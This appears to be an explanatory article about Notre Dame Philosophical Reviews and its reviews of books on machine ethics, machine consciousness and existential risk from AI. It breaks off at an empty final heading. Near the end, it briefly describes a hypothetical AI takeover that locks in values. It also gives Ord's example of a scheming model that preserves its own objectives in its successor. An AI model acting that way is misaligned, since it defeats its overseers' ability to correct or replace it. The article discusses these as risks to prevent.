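# Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews and its reviews of books on AI and superintelligence

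## What is Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, and which books on AI has it reviewed?

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (NDPR) is an online academic journal that publishes only reviews of philosophy books. Gary Gutting and Anastasia Friel Gutting founded it at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, and it began publication in January 2002. It is free to read and has no print edition. Most of its reviews cover standard topics in academic philosophy, such as Kant, free will, the nature of time and Confucian ethics. A small number deal with AI, with machines that make moral decisions, or with the chance that humanity's future goes badly wrong. These are useful because they show how professional philosophers responded, at some length and under their own names, to books that helped to shape the debate about AI risk. Each review gives the reviewer's own judgement, and the journal takes no collective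 position.

### The journal and its editors

Until 2019 the Guttings ran NDPR themselves, with advice from an editorial board and help from a part-time assistant. Jc Beall, a later editor, called their work a labour of love in a statement published in *Update on Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* (2021) on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports. After Gary Gutting died in January 2019, his widow, who had become his co-editor, sent the board a notice suspending publication for at least a month (Leiter Reports, 2019).

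Beall, also at Notre Dame, was editor by April 2021. Christopher Shields then succeeded him, according to *Christopher Shields*, the university's short notice of the appointment. Shields is still editor, Kirsten Anderson is managing editor, and Virginia Hannahan is editorial assistant.

In a message printed by Leiter Reports (2024), Shields said that while he taught at Notre Dame, he received a one-course reduction for editing the journal. He has since left the university and edits it unpaid, though Notre Dame still supports the other two posts. The journal could publish about 120 reviews a year, but in his view it was limited by reviewers not sending in the reviews it had commissioned, rather than by money.

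NDPR used to publish many more reviews. It restarts its numbering each month, so the last number roughly indicates that month's output. The list reached 35 in September 2014 and 32 in October 2014, but only 10 in October 2025. Ten a month is close to the 120 a year that Shields gave as the journal's capacity, so deliveries have probably picked up since he wrote. But it is still less than a third of the 2014 rate, and a book that would have been reviewed then may easily be missed now.

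### How a review comes about

The NDPR editorial board normally commissions reviews by invitation, and it vets them. The journal does not accept unsolicited reviews, but it welcomes proposals from qualified people, normally those with a doctorate in philosophy or another relevant discipline. The board considers each proposal before deciding whether to invite a review. The journal previously refused even proposals, according to a description of itself reproduced in Ancient World Online (2015), a blog that lists free resources on antiquity.

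All seven reviewers in the table below are philosophers, although "another relevant discipline" could include computer science. They are therefore probably at their best when judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, what a moral theory implies, and whether an author has defined a term well. They have no special authority on how fast AI will improve or whether a given safety technique will work.

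The board has 66 members, including David Chalmers, who is best known for his work on consciousness, Jeff McMahan, who works on the ethics of killing and of creating people, and Mathias Risse, a political philosopher at Harvard. Risse also wrote one of the books in the table, which is not unusual, since NDPR often reviews books by board members. In June and July 2026 it reviewed Allen Buchanan's *Political Tribalism*, Brian Leiter's *From a Realist Point of View* and Thom Brooks's *Political Philosophy*, all by members of the board. The board's members are prominent philosophers, so a rule against reviewing their books would leave a large gap in the journal's coverage.

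Reviews are normally 1,500 to 2,000 words long, though in 2015 the upper figure was 2,500. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has 328 pages of text, so a 2,000-word review would come to about six words per page. That is enough to set out a book's main argument and press one or two objections properly, but not to test every step or work through the replies an author might give. A reviewer may pass over a chapter simply for lack of room, so the omission doesn't imply agreement.

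### Superintelligence and existential risk

A superintelligence is an artificial system that far exceeds human intelligence in practically every field. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but they fall far short of this definition because they can only play chess. A superintelligence would outdo people at chess, physics, persuasion, military planning and writing software, including the software for its own successors. The definition covers only ability, not whether the system would be conscious or what it would try to achieve.

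An existential catastrophe is the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The term covers human extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover, and a permanent dystopia, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. The Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population in a few years, but it was not an existential catastrophe, because the population grew back and European history went on.

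An existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe. People often confuse the two, and the difference matters for reading the reviews fairly. Someone who thinks AI poses an existential risk need not think AI will probably destroy us. They may put the chance at one in a hundred and think that is far too high, given what would be lost. A critic can then dispute the estimate of the chance, the estimate of the loss, or the inference from these to a claim about what we ought to do now. Moral philosophers have most to contribute on the loss, because most of humanity's potential lies in people who do not exist yet, and philosophers disagree about whether it is bad for such people never to exist.

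### The reviews

The table lists NDPR reviews of books on AI, machine ethics, machine minds and the long-term future. NDPR has published thousands of reviews since 2002, so the table may not include every relevant review. Where only the book's publication year is certain, the table gives that year as the earliest possible date for the review.

Colin Klein's *Book Review of Philosophy and Computing* covers a collection of essays on knowledge, mind, logic and ethics, so AI is only part of its subject. Tim Mulgan's *Philosophy for an Ending World*, which appears in NDPR's list for autumn 2026, is included for its concern with the future of humanity rather than with machines. *Moral Machines* is about building machines that can take moral considerations into account. *The Precipice* is about existential risk in general, including risk from AI. *What We Owe the Future* defends longtermism, the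 view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Matthew Hammerton's *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) concerns a book about what would be left for people to do if advanced AI went well. Risse's book is about what political philosophy should become in a society that runs on algorithms, and the opening of Linda Eggert's review of it also appears in Philosophy News' *Political Theory of the Digital Age*.

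| Date of review | Book | Author or editor | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | *Moral Machines* | Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen | Peter Danielson |
| 2017 or later | *Philosophy and Computing* | Thomas Powers (ed.) | Colin Klein |
| 2020 | *The Precipice* | Toby Ord | Theron Pummer |
| 2022 or later | *What We Owe the Future* | William MacAskill | Krister Bykvist |
| November 2024 | *Deep Utopia* | Nick Bostrom | Matthew Hammerton |
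| First half of 2025 | *Political Theory of the Digital Age* | Mathias Risse | Linda Eggert |
| 15 September 2026 | *Philosophy for an Ending World* | Tim Mulgan | Rahul Kumar |

### Two books that are not in the table

Searches by title find no NDPR review of two of the best-known books on AI risk. One is Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), about the threat that superintelligent AI would pose to humanity. The other is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California. The journal's own lists are further evidence that it reviewed neither book, but this evidence is much stronger for the newer one.

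*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. NDPR's lists from summer 2025 to 23 November 2026 contain more than 150 reviews, but none of that book or of any other with AI in its title. NDPR did cover catastrophe in the same period, reviewing Ross Mittiga's *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe* and Roy Scranton's *Impasse*, which is about climate change and the limits of progress.

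This evidence has a small gap because, for 4 December 2025 to the end of January 2026 and for March 2026, it relies on NDPR's mailing list, which is incomplete. The list omits four reviews that NDPR's archive page dates to the last week of February 2026, so it could also have omitted a review from one of the other months. It would be odd, though, if both the list and the title searches had missed a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

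The journal may still review the book. In 2015 it aimed to publish reviews within six to twelve months of a book's appearance, and by late November 2026 this book was fourteen months old. But Risse's book came out in 2023 and was reviewed about two years later. The lack of a review is also weak evidence of what the journal thinks of the book. Shields describes commissioned reviews that never arrive, so the journal may have asked someone who did not deliver. Or the board may have thought the book fell outside its field, since neither author is an academic philosopher and the book is for general readers. That second explanation is not very convincing on its own, because *The Precipice* and *What We Owe the Future* were also for general readers, although their authors were both philosophers at Oxford.

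*Superintelligence* was the kind of book NDPR aimed to review. It was written by a philosopher at Oxford and published by Oxford University Press. In 2014 NDPR was reviewing about thirty books a month, and its stated goal was to cover a good majority of the scholarly philosophy books published each year. But the book does not appear in NDPR's lists for 3 September to 30 October 2014, 23 November to 18 December 2014, or January 2015. The closest book to AI on these lists is probably David Danks's *Unifying the Mind*, about cognitive representations as graphical models, which Steven Horst reviewed in December 2014.

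*Superintelligence* first appeared in July 2014, so a review that met the journal's target would have come out between January and July 2015. Of the months just listed, only January falls in that window, so the title searches are better evidence of whether the journal reviewed the book. Philosophers did review it elsewhere. For example, Paul D. Thorn's *Nick Bostrom: Superintelligence* appeared in *Minds and Machines*, a journal on philosophy and AI.

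## How did reviewers judge attempts to build moral machines and accounts of machine minds?

When Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen published *Moral Machines*, few people were trying to build such machines. Peter Danielson, who reviewed the book for NDPR in 2009, called its general framework excellent but spent most of the review on the framework's flaws. He thought it deserved this attention because ideas that become prominent early in a field can shape later work. For example, Isaac Asimov devised his three laws of robotics to generate stories, yet many people take them for ideal rules for real machines.

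### The framework of *Moral Machines*

Wallach and Allen define an artificial moral agent as a machine that monitors and adjusts its behaviour in light of the harms it may cause or the duties it may neglect, which they call functional morality. A delivery robot that slows down near children because it might hit one would qualify, whether or not it feels anything. Danielson approved of this undemanding definition, since requiring full conscious moral agency would rule out artificial moral agents from the start.

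Wallach and Allen sort the research by how a machine gets its morality. In top-down design, programmers write an ethical theory directly into the machine. In bottom-up design, the machine acquires its behaviour through artificial evolution or machine learning. Hybrids combine the two. A top-down delivery robot might carry a rule against endangering pedestrians and work out what the rule requires at each crossing, while a bottom-up one would go through many trials in which near misses counted against it. Wallach and Allen also want more research on the role of emotions in ethical decisions and on robots that think in humanlike ways.

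### Can an ethical principle be programmed?

Wallach and Allen concluded that top-down ethics was "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions". They meant utilitarianism, which tells an agent to bring about the best total consequences, and Kantian deontology, which tests the principle behind an act. They also doubted that any consistent principle could capture people's complex moral intuitions.

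Danielson replied with a program that Pereira and Saptawijaya had described in 2007. The program deals with trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. Most people think it permissible to divert the trolley onto a side track where it will kill one person, but wrong to push a man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley, though both acts kill one person to save five. Pereira and Saptawijaya took such judgements from research by Hauser and Mikhail, who had found them widely shared among people of different backgrounds.

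They then observed that the judgements fit the principle of double effect. This principle allows someone to cause harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, but not to use the harm as the means. The person on the side track dies as a side effect, because the plan would still work if the track were empty, but the harm to the man on the footbridge is the means. Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote the principle into a logic program whose agent can look ahead to the results of its options. Danielson added that such a program can give reasons for its choices that people understand.

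The program does more to answer the doubt about intuitions than the doubt about speed. A trolley problem gives two options with certain outcomes and makes clear who is being used as a means. A robot in a busy street would have to work all this out for itself. If it made one yes-or-no choice every second, it would face about a billion possible sequences of choices after half a minute, even without counting what other people might do. Double effect reduces this work a little because it rules out some plans whatever their benefits, but the robot still has to predict enough to tell a means from a side effect.

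Pereira and Saptawijaya gave a good counterexample to the claim that top-down ethics can't be programmed at all, but they didn't show that a machine could apply a principle quickly enough in an open environment. Danielson suggests a better answer elsewhere in the review, which is to give special-purpose robots narrow moralities. Such a robot wouldn't need to search a billion futures because it would face only a few kinds of choice.

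### Which machines need morals of their own?

Wallach and Allen pointed to the 2003 power blackout in the United States to show that the world needs artificial moral agents. Software and control systems at power plants began shutting down, leaving people almost no time to step in. Because a power grid is not a robot in the ordinary sense, they used "(ro)bots" to cover both physical robots and software agents.

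Danielson objected that this broad category makes slow cases seem as urgent as fast ones. Programs that collect personal information from the web are also (ro)bots, but a company does not have to let them act unsupervised, since it could pay someone to check. Danielson had studied the data-mining industry and found that companies routinely treated a call to a free help line as consent to use the caller's information. He would not have trusted their assurance that the software now protected privacy by itself.

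The category also hides ways in which software is easier to make safe. A database can log every access and tag every record, so a program that respects privacy should be simpler to build than a robot that respects it in someone's home. Danielson's example was the Robot Exclusion Protocol, under which a website posts a file listing the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. The protocol is an easy technical fix, but a program can ignore the file. The owner's motives matter at least as much as the engineering, as Danielson's experience of data mining also suggests.

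Danielson next objected to Wallach and Allen's treatment of autonomy. They considered independence from direct human oversight crucial to an artificial moral agent. They noted that engineers often want a robot in difficulty to stop and wait for a person, and asked whether such a robot would be autonomous enough. Danielson asked what it needed to be autonomous enough for, since a robot may do its job well without meeting anyone's definition of a moral agent.

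Elevators are in effect robot trains, but they raise no trolley problems because the shaft keeps people off the track. Factories and mines likewise keep their robots away from most people. Surgical robots work among people, but a surgeon controls them in real time, and Danielson thought this close control allowed them into a field with such strict ethical standards. He didn't think human control solved every problem, though. Los Angeles's trash trucks with robotic arms gave the driver a powerful machine and removed the other crew member, who might have overseen its use.

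These alternatives stop working when there are too many machines or too little time. Danielson cited Sparrow's 2007 argument about military plans to let small groups of soldiers call on large numbers of lethal robots. Nobody could oversee all the robots, so they would have to be moral agents themselves. Sparrow doubted that anyone would achieve this in time and called for a ban. The blackout seems similar because operators had almost no time to act, and Danielson doesn't explain how his alternatives would have helped. His objection is strongest as a demand that designers consider a barrier, a human operator or a ban before trying to build a machine with morals.

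### Should machine ethics copy human ethics?

Wallach and Allen wanted artificial moral agents to follow what we know about human ethics. Danielson agreed that we know human ethics best, but pointed out that we know very little about how to construct it. Researchers still disagreed about the roles of biological and social evolution in producing human ethics.

He preferred moralities designed for particular jobs. The roboticist Ronald Arkin was designing military robots around the internationally agreed rules of war, which let him avoid disputes between general ethical theories. Human ethics also treats all moral agents as equals, whereas robots are expendable. A soldier's right of self-defence might be weighed against threatening or killing a non-combatant. A robot has no such right, so a faithful copy of a soldier's ethics would allow it to do too much.

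Danielson suggested dogs as a more useful model for the foreseeable future. A dog can learn to follow some rules under some temptations, but its owner remains responsible for it.

Responsibility also affects what engineers should build. Wallach and Allen thought that questions about who is accountable after an accident were important but did not solve the main technical challenge. Danielson answered with the example of "black box" data recorders. In 2009, aeroplanes had them and trucks increasingly did, but few private cars did, even though car accidents were the leading cause of accidental death. He attributed the difference to ownership. A company that owns trucks may want evidence about its drivers, while people who drive their own cars have little interest in a device that could be used against them in court. Engineers therefore need to consider more than whether a recorder is sturdy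 and accurate.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes in ordinary English the values the company intends them to have. It generally relies on judgement rather than fixed rules, with a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic trains its models on the constitution, so its method is a hybrid in Wallach and Allen's terms. Danielson's points about oversight and responsibility still apply, and the constitution gives high priority to not undermining human oversight. But his narrow moralities are a poor fit for models that do almost every kind of work.

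### Consciousness as a model of oneself

Functional morality let Wallach and Allen set aside whether a machine has experiences. NDPR appears not to have reviewed several prominent books on machine minds and moral status: Susan Schneider's *Artificial You*, Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience*, Jeff Sebo's *The Moral Circle*, Cameron Buckner's *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, David Gunkel's *Robot Rights* and David Chalmers's *Reality+*. Chalmers's page on *Reality+* lists seventeen reviews, none from NDPR.

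The journal took up machine consciousness in its first year, when Akman (2002) reviewed *Mind and Mechanism* by the AI researcher Drew McDermott. McDermott held that brains are biological computers and that they produce minds. He compared the mind to a window on a computer screen, which exists because the computer holds a description of it and runs procedures that put the description into effect. In the same way, he thought, a mind exists because a brain describes itself as having one.

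McDermott used this idea to explain why we believe in free will. Suppose a robot predicts what will happen and then revises its plans. If it modelled itself as one more object governed by causes, its prediction would have to include the revision, which depends on the prediction, and so on without end. McDermott proposed that the robot avoid this by marking itself, in its own model, as exempt from causation.

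McDermott treated qualia, the felt qualities of experience, in a similar way. A robot may avoid burning buildings because it dislikes heat, but its reasons have to stop somewhere, so it represents heat as bad in itself. He thought qualia were nothing more than this kind of self-modelling.

Akman admired the book. The only shortcoming he named was that McDermott hadn't compared his view with that of Donald Davidson, who believed that everything is physical but that no laws connect mental events with brain events. A more obvious objection is that a robot could represent heat as bad in itself without heat feeling like anything to it. McDermott devoted a chapter to objections, and Akman praised his replies but didn't describe them.

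Akman discussed McDermott's reply to John Searle in more detail. Searle had claimed that any sufficiently complex object runs any program under some description, so that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. If that were true, calling the brain a computer would be uninformative. McDermott answered that in a genuine computation, small disturbances in the object's state should make little difference to the output, so anyone who says a wall runs WordStar has to show that it meets this condition.

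McDermott also thought that a robot could be conscious and still lack morals, because a programmer might transform its values by changing a few variables. He would take a robot's taste in art seriously only if people could argue with the robot or destroy it but couldn't change its taste with a few lines of code. Akman applied the same test to a robot's morals. Today's language models don't clearly pass or fail this test, because a developer can't find the line of code that holds a particular value, but further training can still change the value. A machine modelled on Danielson's dog would also benefit from being easy to correct, so a robot that passed McDermott's test might be worse to own.

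### Can a machine be wronged?

A moral agent can act rightly or wrongly, and a moral patient can be wronged. A newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent. Gunkel's 2012 book *The Machine Question* criticised research on moral machines for concentrating on agency, and accused Wallach and Allen of raising the question of machines' moral status and then backing away from it. Allen reviewed the book for NDPR and openly defended his own work against the charge.

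Gunkel thought it unrealistic to suppose that something could be a moral agent without also being a moral patient, something that can be wronged. Allen replied that a surgeon can be good without ever having had an operation, and a literary agent without being able to write a good book. These examples are weak, since both people can be wronged. His better argument is that a machine that can't suffer can still do things that matter morally, so its designers need to control what it does, whether or not they call it a moral agent.

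Gunkel, who drew on the philosophers Jacques Derrida and Emmanuel Levinas, believed that the question of machines' moral status had no final answer. He observed that animal ethics and environmental ethics had widened the moral community but still excluded machines. In his view, who belongs depends on how we decide to separate "us" from "others", and examining machines' properties can't settle the question.

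Allen found many of the arguments hard to make out and objected that Gunkel had ignored the roboticists. Arkin, for example, claimed that his design would make battlefield robots less likely than human soldiers to commit war crimes. Noel Sharkey replied that robots' perception was too crude to make some basic distinctions between combatants and non-combatants. Evidence about what real machines can do can help to settle this dispute. Sharkey's point also weakens Danielson's use of Arkin, because the rules of war are little help to a robot that can't identify the people they protect.

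Allen could treat control and moral status as separate questions because he assumed, without arguing for it in the review, that current machines could not suffer. If a machine could suffer, its designers would have to consider whether retraining it or shutting it down might wrong it, and the two questions would become hard to separate.

### How should people behave around robots?

Durt (2022) reviewed Sven Nyholm's *Humans and Robots*, which asks how people and robots should treat each other. Nyholm begins with Sophia, a humanoid robot that Saudi Arabia made an honorary citizen, and argues that people naturally explain a robot's behaviour by attributing human mental states to it. He doesn't rule out robot minds, but thinks a robot's inner life would be unlike that of a human or an animal.

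Nyholm's main argument is that human minds, laws and moral ideas developed before robots existed, so they are poorly suited to dealing with robots. Because this mismatch can harm us, we should adapt either the robots to our minds or our minds to the robots. Durt accepted the conclusion but pointed out that the premise about history is unnecessary, since we have reason to correct a dangerous mismatch wherever it came from. The history would be useful if it explained particular mistakes and how to overcome them, but Nyholm doesn't use it that way.

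Shannon Vallor's *Technology and the Virtues* is largely about how people adapt to technological change. Benjamin Huff's 2017 NDPR review presents the book's argument that rapid change makes moral virtues more necessary while creating new obstacles to cultivating them.

Durt's most serious complaint about Nyholm was vagueness. Nyholm mentions several definitions of a robot without choosing one, leaves the relation between robots and AI unclear, and doesn't discuss borderline cases such as chatbots. The review appeared in April 2022. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT that November, and it soon had far more users than any humanoid robot.

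Durt also hoped that attention to existing robots would help overcome what he called an "obsession" with problems that human-level or superintelligent AI might one day cause. He was right that many problems arise well before then, but this doesn't make the later ones less serious.

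## How did reviewers judge the argument that AI threatens humanity's future?

NDPR has reviewed two books that treat AI as a serious threat to humanity's future, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. The reviewers, Theron Pummer and Krister Bykvist, liked the books. They mostly asked what we ought to do about such a risk, and found the answer less settled than the books suggest. Neither reviewer denied that AI could destroy humanity's long-term potential, but neither examined the technical reasons for thinking it might.

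### Ord's estimates

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years at one in six. AI was the largest contributor he named, at one in ten. He put engineered pandemics at one in thirty, and nuclear war and climate change at about one in 1,000 each. Pummer (2020) explained the danger from AI in *Review of The Precipice*, writing that someone may develop a system that exceeds every aspect of human intelligence and has goals that don't fit with our flourishing.

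Ord's one-in-ten figure for AI is the product of two probabilities. He started from a rough expert view that there was a one-in-two chance that people would, within a century, develop AI able to outperform humans at almost every task. He thought that such AI, if developed, had about a one-in-five chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the figures are meant only to show "the right order of magnitude".

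In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that none of his estimates had "moved that far". He thought the news on AI was mixed. Governments had begun to take the risk seriously, but the largest technology companies were now racing each other. The technology had also changed since he wrote the book, when the leading systems learned to win games and it was natural to worry about a machine that pursues a goal against all opposition. Language models start by learning to predict text and don't inherently pursue anything. Ord also thought their abilities might level off near those of the people who wrote the text.

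Both reassurances soon weakened. In the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord said developers were now also rewarding language models for succeeding at tasks. This training was making the models act more like agents again and taking them past human level at some coding and mathematics. He called the case for existential risk from AI "certainly less speculative" than in 2020, though he still respected experts who thought it overblown.

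*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin 2026) reports a July 2026 interview about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. Ord's median date for AI capable of taking over the world was 2038, with an 80% range from about three years to more than a century away. The article gives no new estimate of the risk, but a median of 2038 implies better than even odds of such AI within a century. If Ord still put the danger from it at one in five, his total risk estimate for AI would now be above one in ten, though his two descriptions of advanced AI aren't quite the same.

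### How far should thin evidence lower the estimate?

Ord could base his estimate of natural risks, such as asteroids, on a long record. Humanity has survived for about 2,000 centuries, so the total risk from nature is probably below one in 2,000 per century. AI has no such record. Pummer observed that the total risk for the next century might be one in 1,000 rather than one in six, depending on how sceptical we should be when there is so little hard evidence.

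He raised this as an open question and did not adopt the lower figure. Lowering the total to one in 1,000 takes a lot of scepticism. Ord's estimate for nuclear war alone is that high, so a sceptic has to cut that estimate as well as the one for AI.

One way to lower Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is to deny that human-level AI is possible, as Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith do in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Simon (2023), in a review for the journal *dialectica*, called the book formidable and original. Someone who was 90% confident that Landgrebe and Smith were right, and otherwise agreed with Ord, would put the risk at one in 100. Lowering it to one in 1,000 would take 99% confidence, which is high for an argument about what a technology will never do.

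Thin evidence doesn't obviously favour a low estimate of the risk, since it is a reason to distrust one in 1,000 as well as one in six. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) mocked the habit of making up a number and calling it P(doom), short for "probability of doom". The criticism is fair when people treat the number as a measurement. But a government that refuses to give a number still has to decide how much to spend on prevention, and its decision will reflect some rough view of the risk.

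Pummer called the one-in-ten estimate of the risk from AI alarming and noted that it drew on the views of many AI researchers, but he didn't test it. His review therefore gives readers little help in choosing between that estimate and a much lower one. Ord thought the choice mattered less than it seems, because even a one-in-100 risk from AI would be a key global priority.

### Tiny chances of enormous gains

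An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Ord used this kind of calculation when he told Wiblin that a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, before counting future generations. By the same arithmetic, a one-in-1,000 chance amounts to about 8 million.

Pummer was worried about cases that offer a far smaller probability of a far larger benefit. Suppose you can either save 100 people for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of securing humanity's long-term future. Pummer imagined that securing the future might be billions of times better than saving the 100 people. If it were 5 billion times better, for example, multiplying by the one-in-a-billion probability would give that option five times the expected value of saving the 100 people. Someone who maximises expected value must then let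 the 100 people die, even though taking the chance will almost certainly achieve nothing.

Giving up expected value doesn't solve the problem, because many other views have the same implication. The general result, which Pummer called Pascalian after Pascal's wager, is that however good and likely an outcome is, we should prefer a far smaller chance of some better outcome. He said we can avoid this result only by rejecting at least one seemingly innocuous view about how to evaluate prospects.

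He didn't list those views, but here is an example of how they work. Suppose it is always worth reducing your chance of success by a hundredth of its current value if the prize grows enough in return. About 2,060 such trades, each of which sounds harmless, would reduce certainty to a one-in-a-billion chance. If each gamble is better than the one before it, and "better than" carries over from one step to the next, the last gamble is better than the certainty you started with.

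Ord's figures don't make the risk from AI tiny, but any one project may change that risk by only a tiny amount. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) discussed a plan to bring mathematicians into AI safety. He reasoned that if they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. This calculation doesn't count future generations or rely on minute probabilities. It does assume that the risk is fairly high, because if the risk were only one in 1,000, the mathematicians would have to eliminate it entirely to achieve that reduction.

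A project that cut the risk by one in a billion would, in expectation, save only about eight of the people now alive. It could be better than saving 100 people for certain only if we also counted people who don't exist yet.

### Do all moral views oppose extinction?

Ord thought that most of ethics could wait. Humanity should get itself to safety first and then begin what he called the Long Reflection, a period for working out what its best future would be. He offered five arguments for the importance of getting to safety:

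- An existential catastrophe could make people alive today suffer and die.
- It could prevent trillions of good future lives, along with future beauty and achievement.
- Past generations made great sacrifices for us, and we may owe it to them to pass on the benefits.
- Humanity as a whole should be prudent about its future, as a sensible person is.
- We may be the only rational beings in the universe.

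Pummer thought these arguments drew on a decent range of moral traditions but left out important views. The range can make it look as if nearly everyone should agree, but the arguments from past sacrifice and from prudence each use one narrow idea from a broad tradition, and other ideas in the same traditions may support the opposite conclusion.

His first example was the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Suppose an asteroid will destroy all life on Earth unless we deflect it. If we deflect it, many more people will be born, and some of them will have lives not worth living. We would be partly responsible for those lives in a way that we would not be for an impact we merely allowed. A defender of the doctrine might therefore think that deflecting the asteroid is wrong, or that it is permissible but much less important than Ord supposed.

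This example doesn't transfer well to AI because people build AI systems, unlike asteroids. If a company's system killed everyone, the company would have caused the harm, so the doctrine would count heavily against building the system. The doctrine might still be a problem for a government that stepped in to stop the company, since the government would be in the same position as the people who deflect the asteroid.

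Pummer's second example was the procreation asymmetry, the view that creating a bad life is bad but creating a good life is not in itself good. Suppose that a trillion people will live in the future if we avoid extinction, and that one in fifty will have a life not worth living. On this view the 980 billion good lives add no value that could offset the 20 billion bad ones. A defender could argue that the bad lives outweigh the deaths of the roughly 8 billion people alive now. Pummer didn't say he accepted the asymmetry, and many people would take this result as a reason to reject it. But his point was only that Ord couldn't assume agreement, and the asymmetry has enough defenders to establish that.

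Ord anticipated this problem and suggested two replies. One was that our descendants might travel through the universe and relieve the suffering of alien life. Pummer answered that this would mean bringing about lives not worth living in order to keep humanity going. Someone moderately opposed to causing harm could accept that if it were necessary to prevent much greater suffering. But we don't know whether suffering aliens exist or whether we could help them, so the reply relies on a possibly tiny chance of doing enormous good.

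Ord's other reply was that survival keeps our options open. We can't be certain that the asymmetry is correct, and if we go extinct, we may lose a wonderful future. If our descendants become confident that the asymmetry is correct, they can bring humanity to a peaceful end. This is the stronger reply, but it assumes that our descendants will still be able to choose. Pummer pointed out that humanity might instead become stuck in a terrible future, perhaps with centuries of misery for everyone.

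Pummer argued that even a future that looked wonderful might be terrible. He imagined one in which trillions of people flourish each century and one person is miserable. On some moral views, no number of good lives can make up for certain kinds of misery, and we can't be certain that those views are wrong. He allowed that avoiding extinction might still be better on balance, but perhaps only narrowly.

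People who disagree about how bad extinction would be can mostly agree that a permanent dystopia would be terrible, and Pummer thought that dystopia made up a larger share of the risk from AI than of other existential risks. He didn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that an AI system, or whoever controls it, could keep people alive under a cruel regime, whereas a virus that kills everyone would leave nobody to suffer.

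If he was right, work on AI risk has broader moral support than work on asteroids. The kind of work also matters, because a technique that made AI systems perfectly obedient might lower the risk of extinction while helping a dictator stay in power forever. Ord's one-in-ten estimate covers both kinds of catastrophe, so we can't tell from it whether such a technique would be an improvement.

### Lock-in, institutions and justice

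*What We Owe the Future* also emphasizes the fear of getting stuck. Bykvist's review of the book set out the three claims on which MacAskill builds longtermism: future people count, there may be very many of them, and what we do now can improve their lives. The book defends a fairly weak version, on which improving the long-term future is one key priority among several. MacAskill and Hilary Greaves argued elsewhere for a stronger version, on which it matters more than anything else.

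MacAskill thinks we should try to make humanity's future better as well as longer. He suggests that history may be easy to shape early on and rigid later, so it is important to avoid value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes fixed for a very long time. One of his main examples is a takeover by an advanced, immortal AI system. Human tyrants die, and their successors often change course, but such a system could pursue the same aims indefinitely. Replacing it with a newer model might not help. Ord gave Wiblin the example of a scheming GPT-8 that helps design GPT-9 and preserves its own objectives in it.

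Bykvist noted that some prominent AI researchers and developers take this kind of lock-in seriously, but he didn't assess how likely it was. He focused more on MacAskill's proposals for dealing with such threats. The book discusses institutional reforms to avoid value lock-in, but its advice on other dangers is mostly about what individuals can do, such as donating, choosing a useful career or joining a movement. Bykvist objected that preventing an AI takeover requires legal, political and economic reform within and between countries.

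He suggested a compulsory assessment of how major laws would affect future generations, and an ombudsman to defend their interests, like the one that already exists for children. These measures might improve a country's decisions but wouldn't restrain a company in another country. Ord's proposals in the Wiblin interview fit the AI problem better. He favoured a moratorium on superintelligence and a US–China agreement that each side could verify, perhaps through physical inspections or matched cuts in computing power.

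Bykvist also found it odd that a book about what we owe the future never mentions justice or equality between generations. As he understood it, owing people something means that it would be unjust not to give it to them. MacAskill writes instead about future people's wellbeing. One popular theory holds that justice requires us to ensure, if we can, that every future generation has at least a decent quality of life. A permanent dystopia would clearly violate this requirement, but extinction would not obviously do so, because no later generation would exist to fall below the standard. Bykvist didn't draw this conclusion, but it supports Pummer's suspicion that moral views agree more about dystopia than about extinction.

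### How much may we sacrifice for the future?

MacAskill promises a moral revolution, but Bykvist found little that was revolutionary in MacAskill's three opening claims. Bykvist noted that the Swedish constitution already requires public institutions to promote a good environment for present and future generations. Politicians often fail to act on this, but in his view that failure doesn't call for a new morality.

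Bykvist thought some of MacAskill's further ideas could have far-reaching consequences, including the idea that we should maximise expected value when we are uncertain. Bykvist didn't find this very controversial in itself, but thought it became so if the value of an outcome is the total wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. It would then imply that we should be willing to make people alive today much worse off for a very small chance that generations in the far future will be extremely happy or numerous.

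MacAskill doesn't accept this as our overall duty. He says we may favour ourselves and those close to us, we should never violate rights for the greater good, and morality never requires us to create more happy people. Bykvist replied that the duty to the long-term future must then be weak enough for these principles to override it. MacAskill says we should do "much more" for future generations, but he doesn't say at what point common-sense morality would allow us to stop.

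MacAskill suggests a compromise for when we are unsure which moral principle is correct: we should weight how strongly each principle favours an act by how likely we think the principle is to be right. Suppose you are 90% confident in common-sense morality, under which a certain sacrifice is 1,000 units bad, and 10% confident in maximising long-term value, under which it is a million units good. The sacrifice then scores 100,000 minus 900, so you should make it, even though you think it is probably wrong. This invented example shows why Bykvist feared that common sense would carry little weight whenever an act might affect an enormous number of future people.

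Bykvist had written *Moral Uncertainty* with MacAskill and Ord, a book about how to act when we don't know which moral view is correct. His review mentions a private conversation with MacAskill but not the book. Readers may want to take that into account when weighing his praise, but he still raised a serious objection about moral uncertainty.

### Is it a loss if good lives never begin?

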